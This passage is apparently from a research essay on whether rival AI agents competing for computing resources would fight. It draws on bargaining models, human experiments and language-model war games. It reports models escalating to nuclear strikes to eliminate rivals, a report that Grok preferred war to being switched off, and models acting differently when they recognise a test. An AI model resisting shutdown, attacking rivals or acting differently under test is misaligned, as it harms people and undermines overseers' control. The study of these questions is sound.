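In an invented example of why speed matters, A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prizes from all years are worth 10 in total today. A war would permanently decide who gets the prize and destroy 20 percent of its value. If the odds are even, A expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 from fighting now.

Suppose A's chance of winning will drop to 12 percent next year. From then on, B could get 0.88 × 0.8 = 0.704 a year by fighting, so it will never leave A more than 0.296 a year. Even if B gives up the whole prize this year, A can get at most 1 + 9 × 0.296, or about 3.7, so A attacks.

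If the same decline takes 20 years, the two can avoid war. Suppose A's chance of winning equals its share of resources, and A grows at 20 percent a year while B grows at 30 percent. After one year, A's chance has dropped only to 47.5 percent. B can make waiting as good as war for A by giving A about 58 percent of this year's prize and a little less each year after that.

A steady gap in growth is therefore less dangerous than a sudden jump, and AI systems may be prone to jumps. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects steady increases in data and computing power to produce abrupt gains in ability, and thinks AI systems may also improve themselves. He argues that this would make it hard for AI systems and humans to agree on a lasting peace. The same problem could arise between two AI agents if one found a much better training method first.

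In the example, A's war removes B permanently. If B can recover, an attack only delays it. Suppose A grows at 20 percent and B at 30, and A begins by destroying half of B's resources. A's share rises from half to two thirds, but B catches up after about seven years. After 20 years, A holds 21 percent, compared with 12 percent if it had not attacked. To keep up, A would have to repeat the attack every seven years, or every five if each attack uses up 20 percent of its own resources. A would gain more from an attack that permanently lowered B's growth to 20 percent, so it might try to cut B off from its chip suppliers instead of destroying its machines.

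In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a similar objection about states. The theory of power shifts explains why a war starts, but not how fighting removes the cause unless it destroys one side. By their count, 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended without total military victory.

In one model, two players fight a series of battles and can negotiate before each one. Either could profit from a surprise attack. Neither can deter the other by threatening a long war, because both would want to settle as soon as possible once fighting began. But every battle destroys resources, which leaves less to gain from continuing, and eventually the threats can become credible enough for peace to hold. By then, both may be worse off than if they had given up the prize at the start.

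Resources in this model never grow back. If they did, the two agents would rebuild what they had lost and might again be tempted to attack.

### Dividing income between arms and growth

A can also fall behind without being attacked. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, models two states that repeatedly divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and decide whether to attack. He finds conditions under which neither attacks, and shows that one of the peaceful outcomes is better for both states than the others, though they must still spend resources on whatever arms are needed to keep the peace.

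In Powell's model, each side divides its resources between arms and present satisfaction. A growing agent would probably put much of what it doesn't spend on arms into growth instead. Suppose each agent would grow by 40 percent a year if it spent nothing on conflict, and that each 10 percent of its income spent on conflict lowers this rate by 4 percentage points. If B spends 10 percent of its income on attack tools and A must spend 35 percent on protection against them, B grows by 36 percent a year and A by 26 percent. The gap is again 10 points, so A's share falls to 12 percent after 20 years, even though B has never used the tools.

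An agent that can restore itself within hours may not need expensive protection. It could let some attacks succeed and invest the money it saved, so fast recovery would help it keep its share of resources as well as survive.

The expense of permanent deterrence can make war attractive, as McBride and Skaperdas's model and Powell's 2006 article both show. Spending 35 percent of its income on protection might push A toward war, though war would save A this money only while B was rebuilding.

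### When an agent cares about its share

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether states care more about what they gain or about how much their rivals gain. According to Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), neoliberal institutionalists emphasize the prospects for cooperation and assume that states focus mainly on absolute gains, while structural realists emphasize conflict and think states are largely concerned with relative gains.

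In 1988 the realist Joseph Grieco wrote a formula for a state's concern that its partner will gain more from a deal. The state values the deal at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap. Suppose a deal brings A 10 and B 20. If k is 0.5, A values the deal at 5 and accepts. If k is 2, A values it at −10 and refuses, even though the deal would have made it richer.

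Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the concern weakens quickly once there are more than two states. Suppose there are ten equal agents, and only A and B make the deal. A falls behind B but pulls ahead of the other eight. If W is the average gain of A's nine rivals, W is only about 2.2, so A values the deal at about 26 even when k is 2. The realist case is strongest for two isolated rivals, which is how most of the examples here describe A and B. In practice, A and B would probably have other competitors that gained from any deal they refused.

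Powell shifted the focus from what states want to the constraints they face. A state that cares only about its own wealth still has to worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival could use it to attack successfully. If fighting is too expensive to be worthwhile, the same state can accept the rival's larger gain. In the 1993 article, Powell even called the problem of absolute and relative gains "superfluous".

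Some disputes are over relative shares, regardless of what the parties want. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of India and China, where accepting the status quo is a relative loss for India even if goodwill follows. Hours on the cluster are similar, since agent A cannot have an hour that agent B is using. Growth is different because both agents can have more next year.

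Whether a falling share of the total matters to A depends on its goal. If A has to run a hospital's records system, it has little use for computing power beyond what the system needs, so 12 percent of a much larger total could be enough, as long as B left it alone. If A wants as many chips as possible and the supply is fixed, its share matters, because an agent with 12 percent of the money can buy only about 12 percent of the chips, however rich it has become. If developers trained A to beat B, its goal is close to maximizing its share.

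These differences determine which threats work. Suppose B threatens a fight that would destroy 30 percent of each side's resources. The hospital agent might lose capacity it needs, so the threat could deter it. An agent that cares only about its share would lose nothing, since an even split would stay even. To deter that agent, B would need to threaten it with greater losses than B itself would suffer. Two agents of this kind, like two fully spiteful ones, would also have no range of acceptable bargains.

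### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In the models discussed so far, equal growth rates keep shares constant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if larger economies grew faster because they were larger. Its author, Tom Davidson, calls the essay speculative and sets aside military intervention. He argues that once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can turn its output into more labor, which produces more output. Growth would then speed up over time, although he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

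The essay illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's initial output and k a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so it doubles whenever output doubles.

In such a world, a single loss also slows growth from then on. Suppose A and B both start at 1, with k at 0.05, and B immediately destroys half of A's resources. A's share is 33 percent after the attack, 25 percent after 10 years and less than 5 percent after 19. With ordinary exponential growth, it would have stayed at 33 percent. The equation gives B infinite output in year 20, so it can describe only a period before growth runs into physical limits. During that period, the temptation to strike early would be much greater than in the earlier examples.

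Forethought then weakens the argument. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so the United States, with about 25 percent of world output, could not outgrow everyone else if the others traded among themselves. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. The essay considers this possible because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

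No country makes everything it needs, so the leader would have to accept slower growth for a while as it cut its ties. Its partners might also fear that they would be next. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy technology that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Even then, the others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, unless it had used its lead to claim new resources, such as solar energy in space.

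On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that copying would be too slow. If AI let the leader advance at 100 times the normal pace, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart and copy a product, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the other countries would have AI too. He conceded that a six-month lead might be enough to make copying too slow, but thought that lagging countries could still catch up if industrial growth went on for years after AI software stopped improving quickly. He also pointed out that the leader would need companies such as ASML, which dominates the market for advanced chipmaking machines. ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait and deal with the runner-up.

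A company resembles an AI agent more closely than a country does. Forethought calculates that a company with $1 trillion of physical capital that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. After discussing it, Davidson took the possibility of such fast doubling soon after AGI more seriously, but he would still bet against it.

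If copying works, it also gives a lagging agent an alternative to raiding. If A steals the methods that let B grow by 30 percent a year and can use them equally well, A's share stops falling, whereas destroying half of B's machines would only delay the decline by seven years. Two surviving agents might therefore put more effort into espionage than into destruction.

Even a huge economic lead might not give a country control over the others. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large lead would probably, at some point, give a country the technology to disable an opponent's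 nuclear forces. Another commenter argued that a country with most of its industry in space would have little to fear from a nuclear attack.

A small agent's position would similarly depend on how few resources it needed to do serious damage. With 1 percent of the resources, A might still keep what it had if it knew of a flaw that would let it shut down B's largest data centers. But B would have 99 times as many resources for finding the flaw first.

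## Laboratory experiments with people

In models of repeated conflict, patient rivals tend to fight if the loser drops out for good, but can keep the peace if the loser recovers quickly. Economists have tested similar predictions on students playing for money. Because the experiments can't run for years, experimenters replace the discount factor with a continuation probability, the chance that a match continues for another round.

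### Fights that remove the loser

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in three sessions of 24. In each match, two students competed for a prize of 100 points per round, and each paid a fee of 30, which stood for arming. They chose between "split" and "flip", neutral words for settling and fighting. If both split, each got half the prize minus the fee, or 20 points, in every round. If either flipped, the computer picked a winner at random. The fight destroyed 30 points of the prize, so after the fee the winner gained 40 in that round and the loser lost 30. For the rest of the match, the winner collected the full 100 points each round without paying a fee, and the loser got nothing.

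Each student made this choice only once per match, knowing that the continuation probability was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. With these payoffs, the model's better choice switches from splitting to fighting at a probability of one third. Students who cared only about their average earnings would split at 0, where splitting was worth 20 points and fighting 5, and fight at the two higher values.

The students chose to flip 27 percent of the time at 0, 63 percent at 0.5 and 66 percent at 0.75. Either student could start a fight alone, so peace required both to split. Both did so in 51 percent of the pairs at 0, 13 percent at 0.5 and 8 percent at 0.75.

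The big change came between 0 and 0.5, as the model predicted. The further rise to 66 percent could easily be due to chance, although the average gain from fighting grew from 15 points to 75. At 0.75, students still chose to split about a third of the time, which could only lower their expected earnings. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students disliked the risk. A fight at 0.75 meant even odds of losing 30 points or winning 340 on average.

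Of the 72 students, 39 followed the predicted pattern, flipping more often at both higher continuation probabilities than at 0. In a questionnaire afterwards, 52 students wrote that they had been more likely to flip as the probability rose, and explained why. Thirty-five of them had followed the pattern, compared with 4 of the other 20. Students who understood the game therefore seem to have been more likely to follow the pattern, though McBride and Skaperdas concede that the question may have prompted the answer.

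The two students in a pair chose before the draw, when their interests were not opposed. Both expected the same number of points from a fight, and at 0.5 and 0.75 both expected more from fighting than from settling. The experiment shows that people will often accept an even gamble to avoid the expense of armed peace. It does not show that they would attack a partner who preferred to be left alone. The students also had no option to disarm.

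A longer future can also encourage conflict without any arming. McBride and Skaperdas report that Tingley found a similar effect in a 2011 experiment on bargaining with a side whose power is declining.

### Games in which nobody drops out

McBride and Skaperdas took their three continuation probabilities from an earlier experiment at the same university to make the results comparable. Dal Bó (*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, 2005) had 390 students play a prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each player got 65 points per round if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 100 and the other 10. Players chose again in every round, so they could respond to a partner's defection by defecting too.

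| Continuation probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser drops out: chose conflict | 27% | 63% | 66% |
| Loser drops out: both settled | 51% | 13% | 8% |
| Nobody drops out: chose to cooperate | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Nobody drops out: both cooperated | 1% | 14% | 24% |

The last two rows exclude the first three matches at each probability, when the students were still learning. A longer expected future made settlement rarer in one experiment and cooperation more common in the other. But at a probability of 0.75, both players cooperated in only about a quarter of the rounds, so a partner's ability to retaliate often failed to secure peace.

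Dal Bó also tested whether the students were responding to the possibility of punishment or just to longer matches. Other groups played exactly two or four rounds, the average lengths of the open-ended matches. In the fourth round, 35 percent cooperated when the match might continue, but only 11 percent did when they knew it was the last round, about as few as in single-round games. The known ending also reduced cooperation in the first round, from 46 to 35 percent. This fits the argument that two agents with a known retirement date would have less reason to hold back. However, the argument predicts that fully rational players would not cooperate even in the first round, and some students did.

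Small changes in payoffs also affected cooperation where theory predicted they would. With the payoffs above, the threat of permanent defection can sustain mutual cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least 0.54. In a second version, players got 75 each for mutual cooperation and 45 for mutual defection, which lowered the minimum to 0.45. At a continuation probability of 0.5, both players cooperated 3 percent of the time in the first version and 19 percent in the second.

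In the open-ended matches with a continuation probability of 0.75, cooperation fell from 46 percent in the first round to 25 percent in the seventh, then recovered to just over 30 percent by the eleventh. Dal Bó attributes the fall partly to players punishing defections, and the recovery to some of those punishments ending. Some pairs apparently resumed cooperating after a period of retaliation, as two AI agents would have to do after a raid.

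### Experience and doubts about the other player

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects in their 2018 survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. The probability that a game continues for another round has a weak effect on cooperation at first, but the effect grows with practice. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising this probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation in the opening round from 49 to 62 percent in people's first match. By the fifteenth match, the same change increases it from 20 to 81 percent.

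Cooperation is often low even when patient players could sustain it. Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute much of this to players' doubts about each other. A player who cooperates while the other defects loses something in the first round, so cooperation becomes less attractive as the other player seems more likely to defect. They therefore also ask whether cooperating is worthwhile for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to defect from the start or to cooperate until someone defects.

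In the invented contest where A and B split a prize of 100 and arming costs 30, disarmed peace is possible at a discount factor of 0.40 but passes the stricter test only at 0.57. At a discount factor of 0.5, B should stay disarmed only if it thinks there is at least a 67 percent chance that A will start out disarmed and stay so until someone arms. At 0.9, a 7 percent chance is enough. Patient agents could therefore risk peace with a rival they hardly trust, provided the rival's first attack would do little lasting harm.

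Human subjects do not always take that risk. The survey includes three sets of payoffs with a continuation probability of 0.875, and cooperation passes the stricter test in all three. Yet the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of the seventh match ranged from 30 to 86 percent.

### A cleaner test of elimination

The two experiments suggest that elimination matters, because a longer future favors cooperation when partners can retaliate and conflict when the loser is eliminated. But the games also differ in other ways, any of which could have affected how the students responded to a longer future. Dal Bó's subjects chose in every round, while those of McBride and Skaperdas chose once per match. Dal Bó's players could avoid all waste by cooperating, but in the other game both players had to pay 30 per round even for peace. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gained by exploiting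 the other, whereas the students who flipped gave their partners the same odds as themselves.

A cleaner test would use the game of McBride and Skaperdas and change only how long the loser stays away. If the loser returned at full strength in the next round, a fight would save no fees, and students should split at all three continuation probabilities. If the loser missed one round, the probability at which students should switch from splitting to fighting would rise from one third to 0.5. They should then still fight at 0.75 but have no preference at 0.5.

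None of these experiments includes that change. *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2020) studies people who return after exclusion from a group, not after defeat in a fight. The claim that fast recovery keeps the peace between two rivals is therefore supported mainly by the models.

### Fights that destroy more of the prize

*The Costs of Conflict* (Smith, Houser and colleagues, 2014) made the damage from a fight depend on how heavily the players had armed, whereas McBride and Skaperdas fixed it at 30 points. In the 2014 experiment, 108 students at George Mason University competed for a prize of 100 per round, and each match had a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round. Each player could buy up to five units of arms at 10 apiece, and saw the other's purchase before choosing whether to cooperate or fight. A player's share of all the arms determined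 their share of the prize in peace and their chance of winning a fight. As in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, the loser of a fight got nothing for the rest of the match.

The students chose conflict 72 percent of the time when it always destroyed 10 points of the prize, and 38 percent of the time when it destroyed 10 points for each unit of arms either player had bought. The share of students who chose conflict in every match fell from 44 to 12 percent.

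The two versions differ in how much damage a fight does, as well as in how that damage depends on arms. In the second version, students bought three units each on average, so a typical fight would have destroyed about 60 points instead of 10. The safest reading is that people fight less when fighting destroys more of what they want, even if victory would be permanent. If A and B could disable each other through software and leave the cluster intact, their situation would be closer to the version with more conflict.

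When Smith and colleagues tripled the price of arms in the second version, students bought about a third fewer, and conflict rose from 38 to 55 percent. Fights had become less destructive, and staying at peace while armed had become more expensive. The computer also rounded negative earnings in a match up to zero, which happened in about 30 percent of cases at the higher price. Smith and colleagues do not rule out that the rounding encouraged some of the fighting.

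They also describe a 2013 experiment by Lacomba and colleagues in which the loser could destroy part or all of the prize before the winner took it. Subjects cooperated more when losers had this power. B might have a similar power if it survived defeat and could still damage the cluster it could no longer hold. A loser who cares only about money and will never meet the winner again has no reason to carry out such a threat, but B would, because it could expect to face A again.

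### Feuds

Players who can keep punishing each other may cooperate and still end up no better off. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening studied this in *Normative conflict and feuds* (2012) with a public-good experiment, a game in which people decide how much to contribute to a project that benefits their whole group. Players could punish one another and retaliate for punishment, and the researchers call a series of such retaliations a feud.

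Punishment was much more likely to start a feud when the group had more than one plausible standard of fair behavior, which can easily happen when some members benefit more than others. Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2020) note in *Covenants before the swords* that efficiency and equality often conflict in such groups. A player who follows one standard may see punishment under the other as an unprovoked attack.

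The possibility of a feud sustained cooperation, but feuding wasted as much as the extra cooperation gained, so deterrence worked without producing a net benefit. A and B could get into a similar feud if A thought the cluster's hours should go to whoever used them best, while B thought each should get half. If B punished A for taking 60 percent, A might see the punishment as the first offense and retaliate. A shared rule about what counts as a violation would then do more to prevent a feud than a stronger ability to retaliate.

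The threat of retaliation can also discourage punishment. Nikiforakis found in 2008 that people punish less when their target can punish them back.

### Small stakes and short matches

The stakes in these experiments were small. At a continuation probability of 0.75, the average gain from fighting in McBride and Skaperdas's game was $1.88 in two of the sessions and 94 cents in the third. A student who lost a fight sat out the rest of the match, usually a few rounds, and then met a new partner. With 12 or 24 matches to play, students could expect good and bad luck to roughly even out. An agent facing real elimination has no later matches to make up for a loss, so it might be more careful.

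However, an AI agent that only maximized its expected points would have fought every time at 0.5 and 0.75. The students who settled may have done so out of a human dislike of risk that such an agent would lack, although developers could train an agent to avoid risk or violence.

The matches were also much shorter than a rivalry between two lasting agents would be. A continuation probability of 0.75 gives an average of four rounds, while 0.999 would give a thousand. The highest probability in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data is 0.95, which gives an average of 20 rounds. In the game with elimination, the students' behavior hardly changed between 0.5 and 0.75, so the experiment gives little basis for predicting what they would do at 0.999.

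## Experiments with language models

Researchers have also put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into games of this kind. They resemble A and B more closely than students do. Some change their play sharply depending on how long a game is likely to last. Many will eliminate a rival when they can do so safely, and in simulated crises they have seldom backed down when threatened. But in these games, either the loser is permanently eliminated or the players can do little to hurt each other.

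### How long the game lasts

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. In most tournaments, two copies each of two language models and ten fixed strategies played one another in pairs. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner nothing. The models knew the probability that a match would continue after each round, which was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation only if that probability is at least 0.5.

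Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85 percent of the time at 0.9, 77 percent at 0.75 and 2 percent at 0.25, roughly as the theory predicts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 88 percent of the time at 0.9, 87 percent at 0.75 and 96 percent at 0.25, where games were shortest and players had the least to gain from cooperating. After each phase of a tournament, high-scoring players gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. At 0.25, GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third of five phases, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

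Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main tournaments only once. Many of Gemini's later opponents at 0.25 also defected, which would have lowered its cooperation further. Still, a fall from 77 to 2 percent is unlikely to be chance. At 0.75, both models cooperated about twice as often as Dal Bó's students, but the payoffs differed and many of the models' opponents followed programs that rewarded cooperation.

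The models could not take elimination into account, because their instructions covered only the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and the opponent's past moves. In one tournament, the researchers put a randomly playing agent back in before every phase, so it could not be permanently eliminated. The two models hardly changed how often they cooperated. But the random player had no plan, and the models did not know it would come back.

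Two rivals that survive a raid also need to be able to make peace again. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well in games where self-interest pays, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but worse in games where players have to coordinate. According to *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), this and other work shows that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, for language models as well as for people. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as more forgiving, often willing to cooperate again after an opponent had exploited it. Whether two agents resume cooperating may therefore depend on which models they run on.

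In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), cooperation stayed lower over five rounds in groups that included agents committed to defecting than in groups without them. The defectors remained in play, but they could only lower the other agents' scores, not disable those agents. Five rounds is also too short to show whether the other agents would eventually find a way to contain the defectors.

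### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on threats. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

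The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude 34. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 threats, or 27 percent. They de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

Disbelief only partly explains these failures. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible in 51 percent of assessments, compared with 46 percent for Claude and 26 percent for Gemini. Payne argues that in games without a deadline, opponents mainly believed that GPT-5.2 would hold back, so they judged it safe to advance. When two copies of Claude played each other, both were highly credible, but the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. In the deterrence inequality, a high r does not deter an attacker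 that expects to lose even more by holding back.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Models de-escalated only by using less force. The mildest action they chose was returning their forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of all actions taken.

The rules partly explain this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright, which happened in 86 percent of the games. A concession therefore brought a model closer to permanent defeat. The 27 percent figure also measures compellence better than deterrence. If an opponent was about to escalate and a threat made it stay where it was, the threat succeeded as deterrence but still counts among the 208 failures. A fairer test would compare how often opponents escalated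 with and without a threat.

Payne also found that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. The median of its most aggressive action per game rose from deploying tactical nuclear weapons to threatening or preparing strikes on cities. This fits the argument that a known last round removes the reason for restraint. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadline.

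Other crisis games have gone differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war for several turns. This surprised League and Dawson, who then raised the stakes. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five older models all escalated at first, but peaceful actions were more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Payne's results are therefore better evidence about three models under one set of rules than about AI systems in general.

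### When elimination is free

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine models advised a country competing for a resource. It was the last round of the game, and only that country had nuclear weapons. A launch would eliminate the opponent and win the game immediately, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent ran each situation 30 times per model and language. The table shows how often five of the models launched when the prompt was in English.

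| | Already winning | Even | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 33% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched every time, even though a side that was already winning gained only certainty by launching. Touchent had told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention victims or ethics in the prompt. The results show that many models have little built-in reluctance to eliminate a rival in a game. Because the game ended with the launch, the experiment did not test whether the models would make the same choice if the rival could return.

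### Threats to a model's goal or survival

In Touchent's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was winning or level, but it launched in 90 percent of runs when launching was the only way to win. If agents in real conflicts also escalated when they were about to fail at their assigned goals, B could provoke A by threatening a loss that would make A's goal unattainable. B would do better to threaten a limited loss that A could still avoid by holding back.

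In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how threats to a state's survival affect language models' choices. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 151 scenarios in many variants and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, individual models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 percent of their answers. Three of the eight chose these options more often when added sentences described a danger to the state's survival, but those sentences also suggested a nuclear strike, which may have caused some or all of the increase.

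In an informal test from November 2026, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) reports that xAI's Grok would rather drag people into war than be switched off. This is weak evidence, since a model's choice in an invented story may not match what it would do if someone tried to shut it down. But if a threat of permanent removal did provoke drastic action, there would be one less cause of it if neither system could be destroyed, though threats to a system's goals would remain.

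### Why a game may mislead

A model in a simulated crisis may be acting out a character. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, and models in that role wrote about using their unpredictability as a tool. Payne replies that every model played both sides and kept its own style in each. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the roles and the stories could still explain the overall level of aggression.

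Small changes in wording can matter as much as the strategic situation. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options, and all five responses agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. In Touchent's experiment, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning a contest, it launched in 93 percent of runs if told to reason in English but in 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. When Fitoussi swapped the country names in an otherwise identical scenario, Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China 10 times out of 12 as the leader of the United States, but never struck the United States as the leader of China.

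In the repeated games of *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the program recorded a defection if a model failed twice to give a readable answer, so even a formatting error could look like aggression.

Language models are trained on texts about game theory and nuclear strategy. When they mention credibility or cooperate in a long game, they may be repeating what those texts recommend. Payne and Alloui-Cros made memorized answers less useful by making the length of each match uncertain, and they argue that the reasons the models wrote down influenced the models' choices. Such repetition is a less serious problem for predicting how AI agents will behave than for predicting how people will, because future agents will probably be trained on the same texts.

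The models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. All nine answered the game version, so their answers may be weak evidence of what they would do if they believed the weapons were real. A model also loses only points in such a game, whereas an agent that lost half its machines would have less capacity for its next task.

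### An experiment with and without removal

None of these studies tests two models that can damage each other's resources but cannot be eliminated, and none lets a defeated model return. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers still test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact.

The invented contest between A and B, with its prize of 100 per round and arming cost of 30, could serve as a test. Three groups would get instructions that differ in one sentence, which sets what happens to a model caught unarmed by an armed rival. In the first group it plays on in the next round, in the second it misses three rounds, and in the third it is out for the rest of the match. The winner collects the full 100 in every round its rival misses. The table shows where the threat of permanent arming could keep both models disarmed.

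| Continuation probability | No removal | Return after missing three rounds | Permanent removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no | no | no |
| 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |

If models disarmed mainly in the cases marked yes in the table, that would be the first direct evidence from AI systems that fast recovery supports peace. If they disarmed equally often in all three groups, something other than recovery would be keeping them peaceful. The row for 0.3 would show which models cooperate out of habit, as GPT-4o mini did.

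Half the pairs could exchange messages before each round, as in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), where the messages were not binding and did not have to be true. Comparing pairs with and without messages would show whether threats prevent attacks. With 100 pairs in each of the 18 combinations, two models would make at most about 20,000 decisions on average, fewer than in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments.

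Experimenters should write the instructions in neutral words, as McBride and Skaperdas did with their students, and repeat the test in several wordings and languages. A fixed program should work out the results of each round. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a language model acting as referee can itself cause escalation.

Another version could give each model a store of points that its rival can partly but never completely destroy. By varying the maximum damage, experimenters could measure how large it must be to deter an attack. They could also raise the continuation probability to 0.999, since language models, unlike students, can play matches of a thousand rounds.

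## Historical data on states that could not eliminate each other

Political scientists have counted conflicts between the same pairs of states back to 1816. In many of these pairs neither side could eliminate the other, so the records offer some evidence of how long such conflicts last, how severe they become and what ends them. India and Pakistan, for example, have been in conflict since 1947, while matches between students or language models seldom last more than a few dozen rounds.

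### Counting rivalries

Most of this research uses the militarized dispute as its basic unit, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz identified 1,166 rivalries since 1816, including those of states that clashed only once or twice. They classed 63 of these, about 5 percent, as enduring rivalries, meaning at least six disputes over at least 20 years. The 63 include rivalries between the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and its Arab neighbors.

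*The New Rivalry Dataset* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl, 2006) extended the data to 2001 and put more weight on whether two states' disputes were linked, for example by a common issue. Without that condition, a quarrel over fishing and an unrelated border clash could count toward the same rivalry. Other researchers define rivalry by whether two governments regard each other as threatening competitors. Published lists contain from 34 to 290 rivalries, depending on the definition.

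Rivals account for about two thirds of disputes between states and a similar share of wars, according to *Perceptions of Rivalry*. The figure for disputes is partly circular, since pairs of states are usually classed as rivals because they have had many disputes. The figure for wars comes from researchers who identify rivals by how governments see each other, so it is better evidence that a few hostile pairs do much of the fighting.

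Enduring rivalries are also long partly by definition, since a rivalry must last at least 20 years to count as one. Lists based on disputes generally treat a rivalry as over after a decade or more without a dispute, so an "ending" can be a treaty, the disappearance of one state, or just a long pause.

### Why some rivalries last

One explanation is that rivalries settle into a pattern early and keep to it. Klein and colleagues found that most wars between rivals occur at or near the start of the rivalry, which counts against the idea that rivals usually go to war only after a long series of smaller crises. But this does not prove that early fighting causes later hostility, since a badly drawn border, for example, may cause both.

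Other scholars put more emphasis on unresolved territorial disputes. Ecuador and Peru fought over the same stretch of border in 1941, 1981 and 1995, and their rivalry ended after they settled the border in 1998. If territory is the main cause of such rivalries, conflict between A and B depends more on whether they can agree on who controls the cluster than on a history of raids.

Diehl and Goertz stress that political shocks, such as world wars, revolutions and the birth of new states, can start or end rivalries. The Cold War ended amid upheaval in the Soviet Union. But shocks are common enough that one can be found shortly before many events, and many rivalries survive them. India and Pakistan are still rivals after the breakup of Pakistan, several Pakistani coups and the arrival of nuclear weapons.

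### Whether survival causes long conflict

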